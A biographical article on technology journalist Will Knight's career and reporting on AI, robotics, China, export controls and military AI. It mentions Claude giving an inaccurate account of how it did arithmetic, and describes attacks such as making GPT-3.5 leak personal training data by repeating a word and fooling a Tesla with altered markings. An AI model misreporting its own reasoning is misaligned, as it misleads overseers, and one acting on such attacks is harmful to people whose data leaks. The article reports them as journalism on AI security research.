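# Will Knight: a career in AI journalism from New Scientist to WIRED

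## Who is Will Knight, and how did he come to write about AI?

Will Knight is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI) for the American technology magazine WIRED. He previously spent eleven years at MIT Technology Review, where he became senior editor for AI. Before that he worked in Britain for the science weekly New Scientist. In a 2023 podcast interview with the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, he said AI was "a bit of a backwater" when he first took up the subject.

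In outline, his career runs like this:

- 1999 to 2000: ZDNet UK, a technology news site, publishes stories about hackers under the byline Will Knight. The writer is probably the same man.
- Until 2008: he works at New Scientist. The year he started is uncertain, but he was writing there by June 2005.
- 2008 to 2019: he works at MIT Technology Review.
- 2019 onwards: he covers AI for WIRED, as a senior writer.

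The 2008 date comes from his old staff page, MIT Technology Review's *Will Knight*, where the latest story is dated 21 October 2019. When Talking Biz News, a site that covers business journalists, announced that WIRED had hired him, he was still at the magazine and due to start his new job the next week. He therefore probably moved in late 2019.

Knight is easily confused with Will Douglas Heaven, another journalist who covers AI. Heaven also came from New Scientist, where he was chief technology editor, and later became senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review. His staff page there, *Will Douglas Heaven*, also lists a period as founding editor of the BBC website Future Now and a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London, neither of which applies to Knight. A reference to "Will, the AI editor at MIT Technology Review" would have meant Knight in the summer of 2019 but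 now means Heaven.

### The hacker stories at ZDNet UK

The earliest work that may be Knight's, *UK hackers have an easy life* (Knight, 1999), is not about AI. It reported the opinions of Mathew Bevan, a Welsh former hacker famous for getting into Pentagon computers from his bedroom in Cardiff. According to the story, a court had acquitted Bevan in 1997 of endangering US national security. Bevan thought British hackers were treated leniently because the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 was vague and because newspapers liked a "cool hacker" and their sympathy influenced juries. He admitted, however, that tabloid outrage had helped send one especially destructive hacker to prison.

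The other people in the story only partly agreed with him. Peter Sommer, a research fellow at the London School of Economics and the author of the *Hacker's Handbook*, considered the law "fairly effective". He attributed the shortage of cases to cost, since police and courts gain little by prosecuting someone who has broken into a computer but done nothing else illegal. Kevin Street of the security company Symantec attributed it to embarrassment, since companies are not keen to publicise break-ins.

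Sixteen months later, Knight (2000) reported in *Herbless the hacker goes legitimate* that a hacker known as "Herbless" wanted paid security work. Herbless had defaced websites of the bank HSBC with complaints about fuel tax, and government sites with a protest about smoking policy. The hacker claimed never to have stolen personal or financial data, and to have helped many companies fix their networks for free. Bevan, quoted this time as the founder of a security company, warned that the illegal activity "may come back and bite him". Neil Barrett, a consultant who had seen a security evaluation by Herbless, acknowledged the hacker's technical ability but doubted that a team could trust him or her.

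The Will Knight who wrote for ZDNet UK is probably the same person, but this isn't certain. Neither story has any biographical detail about its writer. The one link is a line in the Talking Biz News notice, according to which Knight had also worked at CNET, an American technology news company. Histories of the dot-com years usually have CNET taking over ZDNet in 2000. If that is right, someone who wrote for ZDNet UK that autumn could fairly say that he had worked at CNET, although Knight's CNET job could have been a different one. The ZDNet UK writer was also a technology reporter in Britain at about the right time.

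Knight told the Carnegie Council that he began writing about AI when he "came out of college" and joined New Scientist. If the ZDNet UK byline is his, that account leaves out well over a year of news reporting. He probably compressed the story, since he was asked what AI looked like when he first covered it and had no particular reason to mention an earlier job writing about hackers.

### His job at New Scientist

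Sources describe his job at the magazine differently. Stanford HAI's *Will Knight*, a biography on the website of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, says he was "an editor and writer". Chineasy's *Will Knight*, a profile by a Chinese-language teaching company from his years at MIT Technology Review, says he was the "online editor". The two descriptions are compatible, since an online editor at a weekly would both commission and write.

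It is unclear where Knight held a third title, online managing editor. Talking Biz News repeated a sentence from his MIT staff page saying that he joined in 2008 from New Scientist, and added that he "was also online managing editor for the publication", which could mean either magazine. The Chineasy profile slightly supports New Scientist, but it is safer to credit him only as "online editor" there and leave the other title unassigned.

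Knight describes himself more modestly as "part of the technology team". He was keen to write about AI partly because it had always fascinated him. He was drawn to the scientific effort to advance machine intelligence, which he saw as closely connected to the history of computing.

### What AI looked like from that desk

Knight remembers the field as being in an "AI winter" early in his career. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall after disappointing results. This one followed a boom in the 1980s. In *21st-Century AI*, the computer scientist Tim Menzies (2003) recounted that early successes with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, sent attendance at AI conferences soaring and set off a rush of North American start-ups. Expectations became unrealistic, as they later did for internet companies, and the boom collapsed.

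Menzies argued that the AI winter was over and that by 2003 the field had many reasons to be proud. Knight could therefore be said to have started out either during a winter or just after one. Researchers could see steady progress on particular problems, but a young reporter looking for signs of machine intelligence would have found little, while the internet boom was under way elsewhere in technology.

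Knight recalls buying a university textbook on AI at the time. It quickly covered neural networks, now the basis of nearly everything he writes about, in "a small chapter."

A neural network is a program of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns the strengths of its connections from examples. *The robot that thinks like you* (2005), a feature Douglas Fox wrote for New Scientist while Knight worked there, describes a network that learns to recognise abnormal cells in smear tests. It adjusts the connections between its units until outside feedback indicates that it is doing the job well, so nobody has to specify what an abnormal cell looks like. Fox also noted that such systems were limited at the time because training fitted each one to a single task.

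Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, where each layer works on the output of the one before. In a network that sorts photographs, the first layers may respond to edges, later ones to shapes and the last ones to whole objects. Most AI progress since about 2012 has come from deep learning, because researchers finally had enough examples and fast enough chips to train large networks. Knight's textbook would have given a student little reason to expect this.

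The machine learning that did impress him was in email spam filters. Early filters relied on rules that people wrote, such as blocking any message with a certain phrase in it. A Bayesian filter learns from messages that its user has marked as junk or wanted. If a word occurs in 20% of junk messages and 1% of wanted ones, and the two kinds of mail are equally common, a new message with that word in it has a 20 in 21 chance of being junk, or about 95%. The filter calculates these probabilities for many words and combines them into one for the whole message.

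The idea became popular through an essay by the programmer Paul Graham (2002), *A Plan for Spam*. Four months later Graham (2002) reported that filters of this kind routinely caught over 99% of junk mail and hardly ever blocked a real message. He was getting about 45 junk emails a day, and about one a week reached his inbox. In a talk the next year, *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) acknowledged that the method was older than his essay, as readers had pointed him to research papers from 1998. By then Microsoft was also using a Bayesian filter in its internet software, MSN 8, according to KDnuggets' *Bayesian filtering against spam?* (2003), an item in a data-mining newsletter. The item credited part of the filter's accuracy to its use of words that are rare in spam as well as words that are common in it.

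In the original essay, Graham asked how much one would have to do, "short of AI", to automate the sorting of mail. He didn't think of his filter as AI. Knight later counted it as an early sign that something was changing, and told the Carnegie Council that advances in computer science are often indistinguishable from what people call AI. That partly explains how the field could be in a slump while its methods were spreading through email.

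### Kasparov and the chess computers

The most famous AI of the period, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997. Friedel (2026) recalls in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* that this was the first time a machine had beaten a reigning champion in standard tournament play. Knight described Deep Blue as specially made chips doing something "very old-fashioned", looking as many moves ahead as possible, with some clever rules of thumb on top. It didn't learn chess from examples the way a spam filter learns to recognise junk mail.

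Knight says he talked to the people who built Deep Blue and that he interviewed Kasparov, "which was great fun". He doesn't say when or for which publication.

An obvious candidate is New Scientist's *Every move you make* (2003), a four-page interview with Kasparov printed on 12 July 2003. Kasparov said he kept playing against computers because he had felt from an early age that it was his duty to be at the edge of the game's development, and he had realised that chess and computing would develop together. Early chess programs had excited him in 1984 and 1985, and he had encouraged a group of German developers to build ChessBase, a database that helps players prepare and analyse games.

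The New Scientist interview was timely because Kasparov had played the program Deep Junior in New York that winter, in a million-dollar match that was his first against a computer since losing to Deep Blue. According to Chess Scotland's *New York* (2003), he outplayed the machine in the first two games, blundered a drawn position into a loss in the third, and then seemed to lose his nerve, agreeing to early draws in the last two for a 3–3 result. A box published with the interview compared Deep Junior with Deep Blue.

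All this fits Knight's recollection, but a library catalogue lists the interview without an author, and no byline has turned up elsewhere. Several people at the magazine could have conducted the interview. It should stay uncredited until someone checks the printed issue.

### The curious robot dogs

Knight's byline is certainly on *Robo-pups created with curiosity in mind* (Knight, 2005), which New Scientist's online news service ran on 22 June 2005. The story describes an experiment at Sony's research laboratory in Paris, where Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan wiped the usual software from several Aibos, the company's robot dogs, and rewrote the control system from scratch.

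Knight explains that the new system used two programs. One controlled simple actions and tried to predict their effects, such as how a ball would move across the floor after a kick. The other checked how accurate those predictions were and steered the dog towards activities that it could quickly learn to predict and that still had plenty left to learn. A robot that sought only accurate predictions could sit still forever, since the results of doing nothing are easy to predict. Oudeyer and Kaplan's dog would instead move on to something harder once it had mastered an activity.

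The researchers left the dogs in a child's playpen. At first the dogs moved their limbs without coordination. Then they began to explore and to bite nearby soft toys, and after several hours they were kicking the toys and trying to interact with ordinary Aibos. Every dog went through roughly the same stages, with some variation, and Oudeyer compared this to the way animals learn. He hoped the work might lead to more adaptable robots and improve understanding of how children develop.

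Knight then asked three outsiders about the experiment. Steve Grand, the founder of a British robotics company, and Olaf Sporns, an expert on artificial neural systems at Indiana University, were enthusiastic. Sporns thought robots with curiosity might develop without programming or supervision. Max Lungarella of the University of Tokyo liked the idea too, but the story ends with his doubt: "I am not sure if it's possible to map curiosity onto an algorithm."

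The story gives more space to how the software works than many pieces about robot pets would, and it ends with a sceptic's view, though one short news story is thin evidence of a reporter's style. Knight used animal comparisons more freely than he might today, describing a "litter" of "pups" sent to kindergarten, but he was careful to call the curiosity artificial. The magazine's website linked the story to a piece from April 2005 titled *Whatever happened to machines that think?*, which gives some idea of how AI's progress looked that year. Three years later, when deep learning was still a minority interest, Knight left New Scientist for MIT Technology Review.

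## What did he do at MIT Technology Review?

MIT Technology Review is a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Knight joined it in 2008, but his earliest datable job title there is from 2017. The Chineasy profile, which calls him "a senior editor", must date from after April of that year, because it mentions a feature he published that month. By October his byline read "senior editor for AI", a title he kept until he left, and the profile may have shortened that title. His staff page at the magazine lists his beat as AI and related fields, "including machine learning, automated driving, and robotics".

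In the middle years he often wrote about robots and cars. For *The Robots Running This Way*, a long feature about the robot maker Boston Dynamics, he watched a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Many of the robots froze or toppled over, while Boston Dynamics' Atlas machines crossed rough ground "with impressive confidence". In another story he described a mock town in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where mechanical pedestrians would leap in front of self-driving cars. Peter Sweatman, who oversaw the project, wanted to recreate on demand the rare events that confuse a car's sensors on public roads.

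Knight also tried out Pepper, a sociable robot already familiar in Japan. It was fairly good at telling whether he was smiling or frowning, but he agreed with Brian Scassellati, a Yale professor, that such robots suited only limited uses. In an article about a Stanford University report on AI by more than 20 specialists, he wrote that the odds of AI enslaving or eliminating humankind within the next decade or so were "thankfully slim", and he relayed the report's warnings about unemployment and loss of privacy.

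### The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI

Knight's most quoted article from these years is probably *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, published on 11 April 2017. It is about the black box problem, the difficulty of explaining why a trained neural network gave a particular output.

He opened with an experimental self-driving car that the chip maker Nvidia had put on the roads of Monmouth County, New Jersey, the year before. The car relied on a neural network that had learned to drive by watching a person, not on instructions written by an engineer. The network took in data from the sensors and produced commands for the steering wheel, brakes and other systems.

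In an ordinary program, one line might make the car brake when an object is less than a certain distance ahead. After a crash, an engineer could look for the line responsible. Nvidia's network had no such lines. Each unit in this kind of network only multiplies the numbers it receives by its connection strengths, adds up the results and passes on an answer. An engineer can inspect every number, but usually no single number stands for "tree" or "red light". Training spreads what the network has learned across many connections, each of which also affects other decisions. *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, an article in the American science magazine Nautilus, makes the same point about a network's middle layers, which often show no pattern that a person can interpret.

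Knight asked what would happen if the car one day hit a tree or sat at a green light. Its designers might struggle to find the reason, and the car's system couldn't provide an explanation.

He distinguished this from the mathematical models already helping to decide who got parole, a loan or a job. Outsiders often couldn't see those models, but anyone who got access to one could understand how it worked. A simple loan formula might add points for income and subtract them for missed payments. Deep learning would remain obscure even if a bank published everything. Knight reported that banks, employers and the military were turning to such methods. Tommi Jaakkola, an MIT professor who works on machine learning applications, told him that for an investment, medical or military decision "you don't want to just rely on a 'black box' method".

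Intelligence analysts had the same reservation. When Jason Matheny of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, offered them a hypothetical program that could forecast political instability or weapons tests, they were enthusiastic. But according to Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, they would use it only if they could explain it to someone like the secretary of defense.

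Knight's main medical example was Deep Patient, a program that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York began in 2015. They trained it on the records of about 700,000 people, using hundreds of variables from sources such as test results and doctor visits. No doctor told it what to look for, yet it predicted a wide range of illnesses in new records, including liver cancer. Joel Dudley, who led the team, said other methods were "pretty good" but "this was just way better". Mount Sinai posted the remark on its website under the heading *There's A Dark Secret At The Heart Of Artificial Intelligence*.

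Deep Patient also seemed to predict schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to do, and Dudley didn't know how it worked. Knight pointed out that a doctor would need the reasons behind a prediction to check it or to justify changing someone's drugs. Jeff Clune of the University of Wyoming warned him that a full explanation might never be available. Clune said that people's explanations of their own behaviour are probably incomplete, and that the same could be true of AI.

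Knight concluded that deep learning shouldn't transform medicine, finance and other industries until its creators understood it better and its users could hold it to account. Otherwise its failures would be hard to predict, and he thought some were inevitable. He also warned that using AI might soon require "a leap of faith". In a blog post about the article, the design studio Big Medium argued that designers should work harder on how a system shows its confidence in an answer and how it got there.

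*How can you trust AI*, an article from Warwick Business School, objects that people trust each other without being able to see inside anyone's head. It argues that we trust people because they behave consistently, respond to criticism and can justify themselves, and that an AI system that did the same might deserve trust too. The article accepts that understanding how the system works inside still matters for safety. Knight had partly anticipated this objection. He acknowledged that people can't always explain their thinking, but wondered whether our intuitive ways of judging one another would work on machines that reach decisions differently.

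A network can perform well by relying on the wrong cues, and people may not notice until conditions change. Roughly 25 years before Knight's article, Dean Pomerleau trained a network to steer a van, but it went wrong at a bridge. Only after extensive testing did he discover that the network had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the road's direction, according to Scientific American.

Nautilus gives a more worrying medical example from the researcher Rich Caruana and his colleagues. Hospitals treat pneumonia patients who have asthma especially aggressively, so fewer of them die. A model trained on the records can therefore learn that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and a doctor who believed the model might send home the patients who most needed care. Pomerleau found the fault in his system by testing its behaviour, which slightly supports the Warwick argument, but he had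 to know something was wrong before he could track it down.

Researchers can now explain parts of what such networks do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traced some of the steps inside one of its Claude models. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so Knight's worry has eased but not gone away. When Claude added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got the answer, Claude instead described carrying the one, as schools teach, so a system's ability to justify itself is weaker evidence than the Warwick argument needs.

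### Robots and AI in China

Knight first went to China in 2015, to write about its growing proficiency in robotics. He told Chineasy that the country's history and culture fascinated him and that he was determined to return "with a few language skills". His article that December, *China wants robots to replace millions of low-paid workers* (Knight, 2015), covered the government's plan to automate factory work as part of a wider economic reform.

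His full account of the trip, *China Is Building a Robot Army of Model Workers* (2016), begins in a Shanghai electronics factory with about 15 workers staring at a robot arm that has stopped. The arm was supposed to put stickers on boxes of routers. Nie Juan, who was in charge of quality control, told him it saved labour but was "difficult to maintain".

The owner, Cambridge Industries Group, wanted machines to replace two-thirds of its 3,000 workers that year. Its chief executive, Gerald Wong, hoped eventually to have a "dark factory", with so few people that the company could turn off the lights. Knight explained that this would be hard because most industrial robots need extensive programming and work properly only if everything is in exactly the right place, while a person can adjust to a crooked box without thinking. Wong showed him one job that was hard to automate, attaching a flexible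 wire to a circuit board, and complained that the wire was "always curled differently".

Manufacturers had strong reasons to try anyway. Wages in Shanghai had more than doubled in seven years, and factory pay in Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia could be less than a third of that in China's cities. China had only 36 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with 478 in South Korea, 315 in Japan, 292 in Germany and 164 in the United States. But automation could be slow. In 2011 the founder of Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that makes iPhones, expected to have a million robots by 2014, but the company had managed only a few tens of thousands.

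At a robot conference in Beijing, Knight saw an industrial robot perform a dragon dance in full costume and another robot play badminton with visitors. He also saw a mock-up of a battery factory whose designers expected to cut human labour by as much as 85%. Rodney Brooks, the founder of the American company Rethink Robotics, told him that he made a game of spotting copies of other firms' robots at trade shows in the region. Brooks had just opened offices in Shanghai and was not a neutral judge of Chinese competitors, but Knight agreed that their products were behind for now.

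Knight thought it "very likely" that manufacturers across China would automate successfully and that the country would become a leader in the technology, though he gave no date. The stalled robot arm and Foxconn's experience might have suggested a more cautious forecast, but he based his on economic pressure, the government's determination and the country's growing technical skill. He was also interested in deep learning, which might produce robots that could cope with a crooked box. Wong expected the workers to go back to their hometowns and find jobs on farms or in shops, but Knight doubted that it would be so simple for all of them.

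By 2017 he was writing about China's AI industry as a whole. *The Rise of China's AI as Alibaba and Tencent Fight for the Lead*, a report from Pandaily, a site that covers Chinese technology, credits him with *China's AI Awakening*, published that October. *To Grow Stronger, China Has to Grow More Slowly*, on the magazine's site, summarizes what is almost certainly the same article as a call for the West to copy China's AI "revolution" rather than fear it.

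In January 2018 he visited the headquarters of the e-commerce company Alibaba in Hangzhou for *Inside the Chinese lab that plans to rewire the world with AI* (2018). The feature starts at the ticket machines in a Shanghai subway station, where a traveller could state a destination aloud and get a ticket without touching a button. The machine had to pick out one voice in a noisy crowd, understand it and match the speaker's face to a database, all within seconds. Knight was most interested in the fact that Alibaba's data centres did this processing.

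He argued that the real AI race between China and the United States would be between their cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet. Cloud AI would let any business use powerful tools cheaply, and the company that dominated it would strongly influence how people used AI. Alibaba was then the world's fifth-largest cloud provider and planned to spend $15 billion over three years on a new research institute. A program built by its researchers had just topped an English reading test, scoring higher than the average person. Knight called that result "a bit deceptive" because the program didn't really understand what it read.

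He thought Chinese companies also had the advantages of a government committed to AI and huge amounts of data with few restrictions on its use. Alibaba's sister company Ant Financial judged people's creditworthiness partly from their daily payments and social connections, which he said "wouldn't fly in Europe or the US". The government's interest in social control helped the industry too, and police were using face recognition to track suspected dissidents. Knight asked what values Chinese AI would reflect, noting that Alibaba had no internal ethics division and didn't belong to the ethics groups its American rivals had joined. It was a good question, but he didn't get far with it. The people he quoted from his own interviews and research were two Alibaba employees and two American academics, and none of them discussed surveillance. He continued to cover Chinese AI at WIRED.

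### His last months at the magazine

Knight's staff page lists nine stories from just over five weeks in the summer of 2019. Three were about deepfakes, fake videos or recordings made with AI to look or sound real. The first, on 6 August, was about how unprepared Facebook, Google and Twitter were for deepfakes of presidential candidates. He then profiled a leading deepfake artist and covered Facebook's decision to make its own deepfakes "to head off a disinformation disaster". Another story presented a self-driving bicycle as a sign of China's growing expertise in AI chips. He also wrote about bionic shorts for hikers and a program that learned chess by reading about it.

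The last story on the page, *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019), returned to the weaknesses of deep learning. In March, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent had shown they could trick a Tesla. A hidden pattern on a TV screen set off its windscreen wipers, and slightly altered road markings led it into the oncoming lane.

Knight explained that such attacks use the same kind of calculation as training, but the attacker changes the image rather than the network's connections, moving the output towards a wrong answer. The change can be so small that a person sees no difference. Anish Athalye and three others at MIT had gone further and made a model turtle that an image-recognition program misidentified as a rifle, even when they turned it round or upside down.

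An army could use the same trick to hide tanks from drones or steer a missile back towards the side that fired it. Athalye had asked people in industry whether this worried them, and almost all said no. But the Pentagon was starting to pay attention, and DARPA had just announced a research programme on such attacks. Knight also interviewed Michael Kanaan, who had led the Air Force's part in Project Maven, an effort to identify objects in aerial images automatically. Google had abandoned Maven in 2018 after its employees found out about it. Kanaan thought it would be a big problem if the military couldn't work with the best AI researchers.

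Knight suggested that people who worried about killer robots might be missing a nearer danger, "an algorithmic fog of war" that even the smartest machines couldn't see through. He gave no example of anyone fooling a real military system, but the armed forces were adopting the same kind of software that had mistaken a turtle for a rifle. According to a note at the end of the article, Knight had moved to WIRED by the time it ran that October.

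## What has he reported at WIRED, and which newsletters has he written?

Knight started at WIRED in September or October 2019, after his last regular story for MIT Technology Review on 5 September and before his military AI article came out there on 21 October.

He told the Carnegie Council that he tries to focus on the most important consequences of AI, which often concern the power of particular companies, international relations and the rights of individuals. He balances this with reporting on fundamental advances, because he thinks it is important to understand how the technology works.

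In April 2025, WIRED's executive editor, Brian Barrett, announced that Kylie Robison would cover the business of AI. He said her work would complement Knight's "ongoing focus on the future of AI" (Roush, 2025, *Wired hires Robison as senior correspondent*). The division can't be very strict, since several of Knight's most widely repeated stories are about what companies and governments were doing at the time.

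### China

Knight had written about Chinese factories and cloud companies before he joined WIRED. In January 2021 he covered basic research in a story about the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a laboratory supported by the Chinese government. Chinese companies were already good at turning AI into products, but most of the ideas behind deep learning had come from elsewhere. The academy was meant to help China produce more such ideas itself.

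Within five months the academy had unveiled Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in a neural network. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known large language model of the time, had 175 billion. These totals exaggerate Wu Dao's advantage because it used only some of its parameters on any one input, but the academy clearly had the computing power to attempt very large models. In March 2025 the US government put the academy on the Entity List, a list of organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

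In January 2023 Knight reported on a study of who sells face recognition abroad. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman had counted 201 export deals by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Their paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in AI exports from the United States.

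A count of deals gives a small trial the same weight as a contract for a whole city. It also cannot show whether the technology helped a government suppress protest or the government would have managed without it. But the timing of the purchases is suggestive, and the study gave Knight evidence on a subject he had raised but barely pursued in his 2018 feature about Alibaba.

### The advance report on export controls

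Export controls are government limits on selling a technology abroad. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it revised the rules a year later. In late November 2024 Knight and his colleague Louise Matsakis reported that more rules could come out as soon as the following Monday.

In *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals*, Bloomberg's Hawkins (2024) credited WIRED with the date, but added that the timing and contents had already changed several times and that nothing was final. Her own sources expected the government to spare some of the suppliers to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei that were included in earlier drafts. American equipment makers had lobbied for months against tougher measures. The administration published the rules on Monday 2 December, as WIRED had reported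 it would.

The most important change concerned high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip's expensive processor from sitting idle. The earlier controls had covered processors but left Chinese companies free to buy huge quantities of this memory, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The analysis cites an estimate that the memory accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

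The new rules limit "memory bandwidth density", the number of gigabytes a memory package can transfer per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Anything above 3.3 needs a licence for sale to China, which the government will refuse by default. For a package of 100 square millimetres, the limit is 330 gigabytes per second. Chinese buyers can still get an older generation of the memory, but not for AI.

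Three companies dominate the market, and two of them, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. The United States can restrict their sales because they make their chips with American equipment. Under its foreign direct product rule, US controls can cover goods made abroad with American technology.

The government also added 140 companies to the Entity List. Nearly all were in China, but some were Chinese-owned businesses in Japan, South Korea and Singapore (Fortune, 2024). Many of the companies made equipment or software for producing chips.

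CSIS thought that cutting China off from the memory would devastate its AI industry, if the United States could do it. But the bureau in charge had only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. Industry sources told the think tank that Chinese chipmakers had used shell companies to keep buying restricted equipment. Knight and Matsakis got the date right, but nobody could have known that week how well the rules would work.

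### The Shanghai summit

In July 2025 Knight attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The Trump administration had published a plan for winning the AI race three days before it opened. On the first day China released its own plan, which called for international cooperation on governing AI, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new global organisation for that purpose.

Knight reported on Chinese researchers working towards a global agenda for AI with little American involvement. China had an obvious interest in looking more cooperative than the United States, and a conference its government hosts is a good place to do so. Even so, Knight showed American readers a side of Chinese AI that they were unlikely to see in stories about chips.

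### Military AI

Knight's longest piece on military AI for WIRED is probably his July 2023 feature, *The AI-Powered, Totally Autonomous Future of War Is Here*. It covers the US Navy Fifth Fleet's tests of autonomous systems in the Gulf of Oman. He had become interested in the subject a couple of years earlier, because he thought much of the reporting on Google's part in Project Maven was "very knee-jerk". He told the Carnegie Council that he spent a lot of time building connections and settled on the Navy because its use of AI was moving quickly but had received little attention.

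The fleet was trying to improve what it calls maritime awareness. A navy has too few crewed ships to watch a large stretch of sea constantly. Cheap uncrewed boats with cameras and other sensors can stay out for long periods, and software can pick out vessels behaving oddly. The navy then needs to send a crewed ship only when something looks worth checking.

Knight was far less confident in the interview that October than the headline suggests. He said it was "not a slam dunk" that AI works or is useful in military settings, and that often it isn't. People inside the armed forces disagreed about it. He was more certain that cheap drones had changed the early fighting in Ukraine, though he pointed out that drones are not the same as AI and that their effect there had shifted over time.

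He also thought that a race to adopt military AI could be self-fulfilling. Armed forces have good reason to keep up with important technology, since it has decided so many conflicts. But if each side speeds up because it believes the other is doing so, deploying AI can become "an end unto itself", whether or not the systems are any good. Knight said some people in the Pentagon had a strong incentive to advertise how fast they were adopting AI, to sow doubt among rivals such as China. A magazine feature about robot boats can serve the same purpose, so the Navy's claims deserve some caution.

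His other concern was engineering. Machine learning systems don't always behave predictably, so engineers who use one in a critical situation have to design the rest of the system to cope with its mistakes, for instance by limiting what it can do without a person's approval. Knight considered this a new and poorly understood kind of engineering. He thought the United States might become very good at it, and worried more about countries with fewer resources that were racing to catch up.

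In August 2023, a month after the feature appeared, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The announcement supports Knight's point that the military was heading in this direction, but it isn't evidence that the systems are useful.

In October 2025 he wrote about a newer possibility, using large language models to direct weapons. A commander could give an order in ordinary English, and the model would turn it into instructions for several machines at once. But a language model can misinterpret a request or respond differently to two versions of the same one. An engineer might reduce the risk by limiting the model to a short list of approved commands and requiring a person to confirm its choice before it acts. Those limits would also remove some of the speed and flexibility that make the idea appealing, so the engineering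 problem Knight described in 2023 is more serious here.

### The end of OpenAI's long-term risk team

On 17 May 2024 Knight reported that OpenAI had disbanded its "superalignment" team, which it had launched less than a year earlier to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that week. According to Gizmodo's summary of the WIRED story, *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, OpenAI's other research groups would absorb the work, and co-founder John Schulman would lead research on the risks of more powerful models.

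WIRED was among the first outlets to report the news. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* credited "Wired and other outlets" with confirming it, while Fortune (2024) credited Bloomberg.

OpenAI described the change as a reorganisation. The company said it had begun integrating the team's work more deeply into its research "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). That is compatible with Knight's report, since a company can abolish a team and keep some of its projects. There is a reasonable case for having safety researchers work alongside the people who build the models. But without a team and leaders of its own, long-term research could lose out whenever a product needs staff or computing power.

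Later departures made OpenAI's version harder to accept. Schulman left for its rival Anthropic in August 2024. Later that month Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that nearly half the staff who once focused on long-term risks had left in the previous several months. Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI, and a headcount doesn't measure the quality of the work that continued. Still, if OpenAI had only been moving its safety researchers to other teams, it would presumably have kept more of them.

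### New instructions for government scientists

In March 2025 Knight reported that members of a consortium of outside scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute had received a revised cooperation agreement early that month. The Biden administration had set up the institute, part of the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in 2023 to develop tests for AI systems.

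The new agreement omitted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members. It also asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", according to Smith (2025) in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, which credited WIRED. The wording echoed an executive order President Trump had issued in January. Earlier agreements had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth, according to B&T, an Australian trade magazine. The new one also omitted work on tools for tracking misinformation.

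Some outlets made the change sound more drastic than it was. B&T wrote that NIST had told scientists "to avoid considering" safety and fairness, and Biometric Update, a news site about identification technology, wrote that they were to remove all references to these subjects from their objectives. Smith's account is more careful. Dropping a subject from a list of skills doesn't ban anyone from studying it, although scientists who want to keep working with the agency will probably avoid it.

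Smith objected to the premise of the new instructions. As her title indicates, she regards the study of bias in AI as science rather than ideology. For example, researchers of any political view can measure how much more often a face recognition system makes mistakes with one group of people than another.

Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. She noted that NIST had long protected its reputation for staying out of politics. In June the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, removing "safety" from its name as well.

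### A system for reporting AI flaws

Also in March 2025, Knight covered a proposal from more than 30 researchers for a better way to report flaws in AI models. One case behind the proposal dated from late 2023, when outside researchers discovered that GPT-3.5 could be made to leak its training data by asking it to repeat a word over and over. The model eventually began to produce other text, including people's personal details.

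Software companies have long had procedures for this kind of discovery. A person who finds a security hole reports it privately, the company fixes it, and the finder can then publish without fear of a lawsuit. AI companies' procedures were much patchier. Some researchers worried that testing a model aggressively would break its terms of use, and a flaw that one company learned about might remain in its competitors' products.

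Shayne Longpre and colleagues set out the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They wanted a standard form for flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for passing reports to every company that might have the same problem. Sharing reports matters because developers train their models in similar ways, so a trick that works on one often works on others. But a shared list of unfixed flaws would also be useful to anyone who wanted to misuse the models.

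### His work in 2026

There is little record of Knight's stories from the first half of 2026. StationLM, a site that analyses podcasts, lists three episodes from that spring that featured him or mentioned his work. They covered military AI, a robotic arm called Eka, and companies' influence over the rules that govern them. Summaries on such sites can be unreliable, so they are better evidence of his subjects than of his conclusions.

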